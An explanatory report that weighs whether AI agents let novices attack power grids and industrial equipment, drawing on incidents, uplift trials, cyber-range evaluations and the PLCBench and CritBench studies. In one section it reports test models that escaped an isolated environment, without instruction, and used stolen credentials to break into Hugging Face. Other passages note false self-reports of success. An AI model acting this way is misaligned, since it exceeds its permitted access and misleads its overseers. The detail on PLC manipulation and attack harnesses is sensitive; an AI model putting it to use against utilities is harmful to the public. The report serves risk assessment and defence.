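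There is no public evidence on whether the attackers used AI. In a July risk assessment, the British government warned that AI can automate cyberattacks and "lower the barrier for entry". It estimated a 5 to 25 percent chance of a serious and successful attack on the country's infrastructure, but that forecast was not specific to this plant.

### American water systems and the AI-generated scripts

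Around the same time, hackers attacked water systems across the United States. The first reports came from Minnesota on 26 July. By early August, the hackers had disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The Next Web later reported attacks in a total of 12 states, with flooding in some places and a loss of tap pressure in others.

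The harm was mostly brief. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes a short state of emergency in Maple Plain, Minnesota, and a short boil-water advisory in a county outside Atlanta. In some places, attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, and utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* attributes the limited damage in Minnesota to operators who responded quickly, manual procedures, and water stored in towers, which keeps taps running while pumps are down.

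Other power plants can cover for a small generator that stops, as they evidently did in Britain. But if a substation stops, its customers lose power unless staff can reroute it, because an electricity network has no equivalent of a water tower's stored supply. A crude attack could therefore go unnoticed at a small generator but cause an immediate outage at a substation.

The case for Iranian responsibility is stronger here than in Britain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing several officials, reported on 31 July that US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely attacker. The federal government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August, but CNBC later reported that the FBI and two other agencies had blamed Iran.

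On 19 August, the NSA and four other federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers searched for poorly protected controllers on the internet and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Energy was among the sectors they targeted most. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such attack tools.

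This is the strongest official statement that AI has already helped people who attack industrial equipment. However, the advisory describes "reconnaissance and capability development", meaning that the attackers were looking around, testing their tools and probably preparing for later disruption. It lists damage that could follow but reports no shutdown caused by the scripts. It also does not measure how much AI reduced the expertise required, or specify whether the people using it were beginners or experts.

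The scripts are also less closely connected to the water attacks than the news coverage implied. Axios wrote that they targeted a device with a key role in those attacks, which is true of PLCs in general. But The Hacker News reported that, as of 30 July, the FBI had seen the water attacks only on one manufacturer's controllers, and the August advisory concerns a different manufacturer's products. Investigators may have found more since then.

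The advisory names no attacker, and Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, calls the hackers unidentified. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber analyst, told The Register that the activity looked like a continuation of the suspected Iranian campaign. If so, AI was helping a state-backed group that already knew this kind of equipment. Otherwise, some of the people behind the scripts could be far less experienced, and the case would be much more relevant to what a teenager could do.

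### Physical sabotage

People without government backing have cut power to tens of thousands of customers, but they did it by damaging equipment in person. In December 2022, two men in Washington State damaged four substations and cut power to about 14,000 customers. Neither needed to know how a control system works. They told investigators they had wanted to burgle a business during the outage. Earlier that month, someone attacked two substations in North Carolina and left about 45,000 customers without power, some for four days.

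In January 2026, saboteurs damaged power cables in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households lost power, some for more than four days in freezing weather. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility. The 2015 attack in Ukraine affected more customers, but for no longer than six hours, for a total of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. If only half of the Berlin households were without power for four days, those households alone lost more than two million household-hours. A small extremist group may thus have caused a larger total loss of service than a government hacking team that prepared for at least six months.

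Two more attacks took place in Germany around the start of September. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that saboteurs caused short circuits at a substation near the Jänschwalde power station in Brandenburg and briefly shut down one generating unit. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, equivalent to several large power stations. The wider electricity supply remained stable. Investigators did not yet know who was responsible or whether the attacks were connected, and were considering foreign agents and political extremists as suspects.

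Machine treats both attacks as low-tech. The attackers may still have known a good deal about the grid, since they chose substations that connect large power stations. The Cologne attack removed far more generation than any of the Polish or British intrusions but caused no general blackout. The attacks in Berlin and North Carolina harmed ordinary customers more because the damage cut off the local supply.

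States also use force when they want to cut power on a large scale. Russia has more experience hacking power grids than any other known attacker, yet it has mostly used missiles and drones against Ukraine's electricity supply. Physical damage lasts longer because crews have to repair or replace equipment, whereas after the 2015 hack they only had to close the breakers to restore power.

### Only states can, or only states wanted to

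Governments or groups linked to them carried out nearly all the known attacks, which may mean that only governments can. The level 3 cases support this fairly well. Sandworm had staff, money and years of practice, and it still needed months to cause outages that lasted hours. No one with ordinary skills has done the same alone, which would be odd if it were possible.

But criminals have had little reason to attack power grids. Criminal gangs can break into company networks, and many probably have the skill to go further. They earn money by locking office computers and demanding a ransom, so turning off the power would bring more police attention and no extra income. A hobbyist would risk prison with nothing to gain. Governments have military and political reasons to cause a blackout, and their hackers have some protection from arrest. The absence of criminal attacks on breakers and turbines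 is therefore weak evidence that criminals lack the ability to carry them out.

Physical attacks on substations make it less likely that only a lack of motive has kept people from hacking the grid. Burglars and political extremists have wanted to cut power badly enough to risk arrest by going to substations in person, when hacking would have let them stay at home. They most likely didn't know how to do it any other way, so a lack of skill probably did keep some willing people from hacking the grid. A model that supplied the skill could change what they choose. A teenager might also find it easier to attack a distant company from a bedroom than to break into a substation.

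Public records probably also miss some minor attacks. The smaller Polish plant suspected its contractors had stopped its turbine, so it reported the incident only for information. CERT Polska investigated mainly because it knew of the other attacks that day. The British generator was too small for its owner to be legally required to report a cyberattack, according to the IET, a British engineering body. An amateur who stopped a machine for an hour at such a site might never appear in the statistics. A blackout affecting 100,000 customers would be much harder to miss, so the lack of known amateur attacks is stronger evidence that none have occurred at level 3 than at level 2.

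At level 2, much of what a state-backed group did in Poland required little more than finding exposed equipment and trying factory passwords. If the entry to the British plant was as simple as the Free Beacon column suggests, a capable individual may already be able to shut down a small generator, even without AI. That person would still need skills the teenager lacks, such as finding a vulnerable site, recognising the equipment and getting it to stop. Until recently, attackers had to have those skills themselves.

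## Can an AI model supply the hacking skill a teenager lacks?

AI models can now do much of the hacking that a beginner cannot, at least against company office networks and under test conditions. In November 2026, an OpenAI model took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help. But in a trial that ended ten months earlier, people who could ask an AI model for advice did not do clearly better than people who could not.

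The newer model was more capable, but it was also used differently. A chatbot advises a person, who still has to type the commands, read the output and work out why something failed. An AI agent does all of that itself, and the person only has to install it, give it a goal and pay for it. Nearly all the evidence on both kinds of help concerns office computers, so it is relevant to level 1 harm, entry to a utility's office network.

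### Novices with a chatbot

RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use AI. They worked on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player must break into a practice system to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges covered computer networks, operating systems and finding software flaws. They formed three chains, each representing a complete attack.

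AI made little difference to whether participants completed a whole chain. The estimated effects were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background.

The groups were small enough that the 18-point gap could be due to chance. If the participants had been divided evenly between AI and no AI, and between two levels of skill, each group would have had about 39 people. If AI had no effect and each person had a 50% chance of finishing, a gap of 18 points or more would still occur about one time in ten. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for those models, but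 it does not show that they were useless to beginners.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, but did not make them better at every later task. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither speedup was statistically significant. Both also exclude people who didn't finish, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would make the measured speedup understate the benefit.

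Safeguards probably reduced the effect too. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

The models in the trial were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were released in 2025, and the newest were more than nine months old when RAND published the results on 28 May 2026.

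### The same challenges with an agent

Four weeks later, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In the earlier trial, human participants had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost none of them solved the harder challenges.

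The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already break into many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Beginners used to depend on attack programs written by more skilled people, but an agent can now write one on demand.

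This is much closer to the teenager's situation than the original trial, and well within a budget of $1,000. But the users were researchers who knew the challenges. They could presumably tell a hung process from a slow one and a real success from a false report, while a beginner may not know that anything is wrong.

One of the agents also had an accidental advantage because it found and used a different model's progress on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right. If a company only partly repairs a system after a break-in, an agent may be able to reuse the first intruder's work quickly and cheaply. A teenager could benefit from that without knowing about the earlier attack.

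The practice systems had no active defenses, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. The paper notes that such tests leave out any help AI gives defenders, and recommends that future tests include people who can detect and counter an attack.

### Simulated company networks

An intruder in a company's network has to complete dozens of steps in sequence, but a single challenge tests only one skill. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Its range "The Last Ones" represents a small company with weak defences. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

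No model had finished this range before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. A later version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was twice as good, but its other results also improved.

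AISI also tracks how long a hacking task models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could manage tasks of about 16 minutes. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer determine its limit. These were self-contained exercises, and AISI warns that they do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

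AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The builders also left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find an unplanned one.

AISI expected the range to last, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time they tried.

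| Range | Model | Successful runs | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Might have succeeded with more time or different prompts |
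| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours and $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median cost is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. At that price, $1,000 buys about six attempts. Twelve successes in a row make a low success rate implausible, though they don't guarantee that a thirteenth attempt would work. If the true rate were 78 percent, twelve straight successes would happen only about one time in twenty.

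Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a network is a different job from breaking into it. Nobody has published how long a human team would need for Zero Energy.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. Given a goal and no further instructions, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. If a model needs only a goal, the person using it doesn't need to know how to hack. OpenAI describes its "Critical" level of cyber capability in similar terms, including models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone.

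### How closely Zero Energy resembles a utility

Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power system. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists its three parts as a corporate network, a management network and a research network. None of these is OT, so a model can solve Zero Energy without dealing with a breaker or a turbine. AISI tests models on simulated industrial equipment in a separate range, Cooling Tower.

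The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. They began on a computer connected to the network, without login details for the network, and were supposed to break into the outward-facing machines first. A mistake in the router's settings let them skip that stage and reach protected internal systems directly, so in effect they began with a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that a model can go from a foothold to control of a network, but weaker evidence that it can get the foothold. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

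The range had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, so a competent security team at a company would have had most of a day to notice it.

Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggest that this omission matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection was 52 percent, barely above Sol's 51 percent. Irregular considers GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI also describes Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved, as hardened, so the two organisations evidently use the word somewhat differently.

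Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, as well as some Windows protections that did not work properly in the simulation. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models only had to obtain the administrator's credentials for the research network. They did not have to stay hidden, keep their access or do any damage.

The test was harder than attacking a real company in some ways. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old computers or cloud accounts to break in through, and the models had no internet access. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

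### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The consultancy Booz Allen left out most of the harness to try to measure the model's contribution in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model attacked a working, defended company network from a computer it controlled, typing one command at a time without a menu of tools. The testers used the network's logs to score each model because models' own reports of success are sometimes false.

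Each model's overall score is the average of its scores for finding software flaws and for how far it got through an intrusion. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. When the testers supplied a stolen employee password, Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt. It was also the only model that could do so from outside without a password.

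This fills part of the gap that Zero Energy's router mistake left, because the models had to break in. About two-thirds of them reliably got in without a password, but most then stalled before they could take over the network. A teenager with one of these weaker models would get in but not know what to do next.

Booz Allen then gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness, and it rivalled Mythos. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) identifies it as the model that had ranked fifteenth, with a score of 13. If a good harness can improve a model that much, a ranking of models tested without one is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with those models.

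The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the report gives no score for Sonnet with the harness. It is also unclear whether the harness made the model more capable, because Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another. Sonnet's low score could therefore partly reflect refusals. The report also does not explain why eight of the 18 models scored zero for finding flaws when it describes near-perfect results across the models on a flaw that the testers had planted.

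Booz Allen (2026) announced the ranking together with Guile, a product that defends against autonomous AI attackers. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about its forecast that most of the models would be able to complete a whole intrusion within six months, although the results on Zero Energy have so far been consistent with it.

A teenager with ordinary computer skills could not write a good attack harness from scratch but would not have to, because anyone can install Claude Code, a general-purpose harness that was enough for RAND's challenges. Security professionals have also written specialised harnesses to test their clients' networks, and criminals now use them. The NCSC reports that attackers combine these harnesses with cheap open-weight models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

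AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months in 2025. It found that a leading open-weight model performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges. On the longer cyber ranges, the open-weight model only matched the older Opus 4.5.

### Intrusions into real companies

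In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI had told the models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" in what should have been an isolated environment, with some safeguards off. Although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, the models found their way onto the internet and used stolen login details to enter its servers, apparently to get information that would help them finish the test.

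Booz Allen adds that a model discovered previously unknown flaws during the escape and the intrusion. It considers the case proof that a model can complete a real-world attack by itself. That seems fair within limits, because Hugging Face had not built its servers as an exercise and the models had picked the target without help. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, so the models responsible were not the two that later solved Zero Energy.

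John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that the disclosure also suited OpenAI, because investors take stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful. This is a good reason to discount the company's description of the episode as "unprecedented", but not to doubt the break-in. More importantly here, the models had reduced safeguards and an AI company's resources behind them, and a teenager starts with neither. The break-in was also at a software company, Hugging Face, and involved no industrial equipment.

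Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Attackers often don't need the kind of original research that Zero Energy required, because many real companies make simpler mistakes.

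Strong test results don't necessarily lead to more attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that the danger also depends on whether attackers adopt a capability and how much harm they can do with it. For example, language models are good at writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in the year after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because writing the emails was never the hard part. A lack of hacking skill is more likely to be a real obstacle, since almost all of RAND's volunteers got stuck because of it, but a teenager could still run into others.

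Attackers now seem to be adopting agents. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The agency found that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no ability that "the typical threat actor" lacked. For the typical attacker, agents mainly make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the same tools would give an unskilled teenager many new abilities. The NCSC has not said how many of the attackers were beginners.

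### Teenagers who have already done it

Teenagers were breaking into large organisations well before AI agents existed. The best-known recent examples come from Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking hackers. In 2023, people linked to the group got into the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly by phoning its IT help desk and posing as an employee. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. In September 2025, British prosecutors charged an 18-year-old and a 19-year-old over a 2024 attack on Transport for London. The attack disrupted online services and cost tens of millions of pounds, but trains and buses kept running.

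On the scale for power grids, both attacks were level 1, though very expensive. There is no public sign that AI played an important part in either. The hackers relied on fluent English, confidence on the telephone, and friends who shared methods and stolen passwords. An AI agent skilled at exploiting software would not have replaced all of this, but it could give someone without such friends another way to break in.

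AI played a part in two Japanese cases from 2025. In February, Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of logging in to other people's accounts at Rakuten Mobile, a telephone company, and taking out contracts to resell. The boys had reportedly bought a huge collection of leaked usernames and passwords and used ChatGPT to help write a program that tried them automatically. The model saved them some programming, but the passwords came from earlier thefts and the boys had thought of the fraud themselves. They got into customers' accounts, which is much easier than taking over the company's internal network.

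In December, Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, that may have exposed the details of about seven million customers. The suspect had reportedly used ChatGPT to help write the attack program. But the suspect was also a self-taught programmer who had started in primary school and won a prize in a cybersecurity competition, and might have managed the attack without AI, though more slowly.

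The reported facts suggest that ChatGPT played a smaller role in both cases than its prominence in the headlines implies. The suspects already had a plan and at least some programming ability, and they used the chatbot much as an ordinary programmer would. This agrees fairly well with RAND's trial, in which models of the same generation seldom took anyone through a difficult attack from beginning to end.

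One teenager did control physical equipment without any AI. In January 2008, a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź used a converted television remote control to switch the points on the tram network. Four trams derailed and twelve people were injured. Police said he had trespassed in tram depots to collect information and equipment, and had studied the tracks for a long time to work out where he could move trams and which signals to send.

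The case shows that a teenager can cause physical harm if a system acts on any signal that has the right form. The attack required unusual knowledge of electronics and of one tram system, and the boy had to be near the track. Today's agents could probably help with the electronics, but they could not have explored the depots. The derailments hurt people, but they were local, like a level 2 disturbance on the grid.

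All of these young people had practice, helpers or a long-standing obsession. Their cases show that youth is no obstacle, but they don't show that a beginner with a model can do the same.

### Whether agents make the uplift trial obsolete

As of December 2026, RAND's trial no longer shows what a novice could do with the best available AI on the tasks it covered, so it isn't good evidence that AI barely helps beginners. Its participants failed at challenges that an agent now solves in under an hour, and newer models have taken over far harder networks.

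But nobody has repeated the trial with novices using agents, and an agent's score working alone is not quite the same as the score of a novice using it. A novice could do better than the agent alone by noticing an opportunity or restarting it when it gets stuck, or worse, for instance by choosing an unsuitable target, believing a false report of success or giving up at the first refusal. Since the teenager knows nothing about hacking, the agent's own ability is probably the better estimate of what the teenager could do, if the teenager can get the same model without its safeguards.

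The trial is still useful because it showed that novices benefited most at the very beginning, when they had no idea how to start. Agents remove much of that difficulty, so more teenagers might try. Those who did would need less persistence than the trial's participants, because an agent can keep working overnight even if the user loses interest.

For level 1, a lack of hacking skill is no longer a reliable barrier. With an unguarded frontier model, a few hundred dollars and a foothold, a beginner could plausibly take control of a company's office network if nobody is monitoring it. The odds are lower without a foothold, though Booz Allen's results and the summer's accidents suggest that an attacker could gain one at many companies. At a utility, the agent would still have to get from the office network to the OT and deal with machinery that was not included in RAND's challenges or Zero Energy.

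## Can AI agents take over industrial equipment?

In laboratories, AI agents can already take over industrial equipment. Zhou and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the best of five models forced a simulated industrial process into a harmful state in 38 of 48 runs against real controllers. In October, models in a Booz Allen laboratory took control of a robotic arm and moved it. None of these tests took place at a working utility. Most involved one machine or one small network, so they are mainly evidence about level 2 harm, a disturbance of one device or one small site.

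### Why a command is not yet an effect

An intruder who can change values in a programmable logic controller (PLC) may still have no lasting effect on the machinery, because the PLC's program counteracts the change. To make a half-full water tank overflow, for example, the intruder has to find the right value and then understand the process well enough to keep the water rising while the PLC responds by draining the tank.

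Two recent attacks on Israeli targets show how much depends on that understanding. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes both, and reports that the security company Kaspersky recorded about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. An intruder at a food producer destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing valve settings, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Whoever wrote ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, finished the code that spreads it on USB sticks but not the code that would have operated a valve. A programming error also made the malware delete itself before it reached that stage.

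Kaspersky's researchers called many modern attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The article concludes that a shortage of engineering knowledge has kept most such attacks from being more than a nuisance for twenty years. That seems right for ZionSiphon, though some attackers may have wanted only to cause a nuisance. If this shortage is what holds attackers back, the important question about AI is whether an agent can supply the knowledge, or work out what it needs by trial and error once connected to the equipment.

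### How PLCBench tests an agent

PLCBench was designed to test whether AI agents can take over industrial equipment. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs, each from a different manufacturer, to computer simulations of four industrial processes. The simulations modeled equipment such as tanks and heaters, sent sensor readings to the PLCs, and reacted to their commands. The researchers could therefore let an agent attack freely without damaging anything.

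The simplest process was a single tank. The others were a heater, a mixing process in which both level and temperature mattered, and a set of four linked tanks in which changing one affected the others. For each process, the agent had to cause a specific harmful state, such as a tank being too full, and hold it for 30 continuous seconds.

The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, the goal and a limited view of how the process was behaving. It also had standard software for communicating with industrial devices. It did not know which protocol the PLC used, what each stored value controlled or how the PLC's program worked. This is roughly the position of an intruder who has reached an unfamiliar plant's control network but has no engineering documents. The agent had at most 100 actions and one hour per run.

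Before the measured runs, the researchers left each PLC and process running for an hour without an agent to check that nothing harmful happened on its own. They then confirmed that the goal was achievable, using a script written with inside knowledge, so that a failed run could be attributed to the agent rather than the equipment. A fixed program scored the runs using recordings of the network traffic and the process, not the agent's own account.

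The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7. Each model tried every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

### Where the runs stopped

The agents achieved the goal in 75 of the 240 runs. Zhou and colleagues recorded how far each of the others got.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of all runs |
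|---|---|---|
| Found the service through which the PLC communicates | 191 | 79.6% |
| Got a valid reading from the PLC | 142 | 59.2% |
| Changed any value in the PLC | 141 | 58.8% |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 57.1% |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 47.9% |
| Achieved the goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 31.3% |

Most failures happened at two stages. In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading. In another 62, it changed a value that the process used but did not achieve the goal. In 22 of those 62 runs, the process never stayed abnormal for five seconds. In the other 40 it did, but the agent could not hold it in the required state. Only five runs ended after the agent got a valid reading but before it made a change that could affect the process.

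The overall success rate is the product of three stage rates:

142/240 × 137/142 × 75/137 = 59.2% × 96.5% × 54.7% = 31.3%

The 59.2 percent chance that an agent manages to communicate with the PLC at all is an average of very different results. On two of the PLCs, agents got a reading in 118 of 120 runs, and on the other two in only 24 of 120. Since each PLC had its own protocol and software, the experiment cannot show exactly what made two of them so much harder. But an intruder's chances evidently depend a good deal on which equipment a plant has.

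The 96.5 percent means that an agent that could read from a PLC could almost always change something that mattered. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left their PLCs open to changes, so the figure would be lower at a plant that restricts who may write to a PLC. Without such restrictions, changing a value seems hardly more difficult than reading one. Help Net Security also reports that between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks saw more than 235,000 automated attempts to read data from industrial devices, but the attempts to change anything all came from one machine. The PLCBench result suggests that the people running most of the other machines could have changed values too but didn't want to.

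Once agents had changed a relevant value, their chance of causing a lasting physical effect was 54.7 percent, but this depended heavily on the process. They succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks. A large power station has far more interacting parts, so the rate would probably be lower there, at least for an attacker who wants a specific kind of damage.

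### The best model and the other four

GPT-5.5 raised the averages considerably. It achieved the goal in 79 percent of its runs, compared with 19 percent for the other four models combined. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 15 successes out of 48, followed by Kimi with nine, Sonnet with eight and DeepSeek with five. GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of PLC and process, although it succeeded in all three runs for only nine of the 16 combinations.

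In 40 of its 48 runs, GPT-5.5 changed a value that the process used, and it achieved the goal in 38 of those 40 (95 percent). The other four models achieved the goal in 37 of the 97 runs in which they changed such a value (38 percent). Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures came before it had affected the process. Its main difficulty was getting an unfamiliar PLC to communicate, and it rarely failed because of the physics.

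In PLCBench, the physical side of an attack was a serious obstacle for weaker models but almost none for the strongest. This is some evidence against the view, which Kundur and the RUSI commentary support in different ways, that the physical side will stay difficult for longer than the rest. The evidence is limited because tanks and heaters are simple and the researchers had told the agent what process it was dealing with. However, PLCBench did not test the more capable models OpenAI has since released, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

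Zhou and colleagues ran two further experiments to identify the obstacles. In one, they replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used a single common protocol. In all 60 runs, the agent then changed a relevant value, but it achieved the goal in only 30. The easier protocol removed the communication problem but left the physical one largely unchanged.

In the other experiment, the researchers repeated 90 runs with the two easier PLCs and the three harder processes, but let the agents see more of what was happening inside the process. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that achieved the goal rose from 44 to 64 percent. An intruder who can watch the operators' screens should therefore do better than one who can only reach the controller. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 spent months learning how the control rooms worked, and an agent with access to the same displays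 might learn some of this much faster.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar protocols and undocumented equipment are "eroding friction", which slows attackers but will not keep them out. Their timings support this, since the 240 runs used 118 hours on the PLCs, or about half an hour each. That is ten times the three minutes that Victor Wieczorek suggested to Alspach, but far less than the months a human attacker might once have spent on an unfamiliar system.

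The 79 percent success rate in the laboratory may not hold at a real plant. The researchers restored the PLC and the process after every run. At a real plant, a failed attempt may trip a machine or alert an operator, and the agent may not get another try. The prompt also advised the PLCBench agents to test small changes and check how the process responded. A teenager might not think to include that advice, although a capable model might not need it.

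Other features made the test harder than a real attack. The rules barred agents from stopping or reprogramming the PLC. Stopping controllers is easier than holding four tanks at particular levels, and it was enough to shut down the turbine in Poland. Zhou and colleagues also counted refusals as failures. PLCBench may therefore understate agents' ability to cause the simplest kind of level 2 harm.

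### Digital substations

PLCBench does not include any electrical equipment. The test closest to the power grid is *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, April 2026), which gave five models 81 tasks involving "digital substations". In these substations, relays, sensors and breaker controls exchange messages over a data network instead of through separate wires.

Thirty of the tasks required the model to read a substation's configuration files, for example to find out which devices protect which equipment. Another thirty used recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, the agent had to interact with simulated devices, for example by opening a breaker or changing a setting in a protective relay. GPT-5.1 scored highest overall, at 86.4 percent. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 scored 76.6 percent, and the smallest model, GPT-5 nano, scored 43.3 percent.

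Scores on the live tasks depended greatly on the agent's tools. In some runs the agent had only a general-purpose command line. In others it also had CritLayer, a set of tools that Keppler and colleagues wrote for substation protocols.

| Model | Live tasks, general tools | Live tasks, specialised tools | All tasks, general tools | All tasks, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
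| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |

Without the specialised tools, the models were much better at reading about a substation than at operating one. Qwen3.5 scored 80.5 percent on configuration files and 25.5 percent on live tasks. It could evidently interpret the terminology, but it could not reliably keep track of a long exchange with a device. With the tools, its live score more than tripled, so what it had lacked was mostly software. Someone with expertise had to write that software, but software is easier to share than expertise. Newer models can also write more of their own tools, as the Astra models did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

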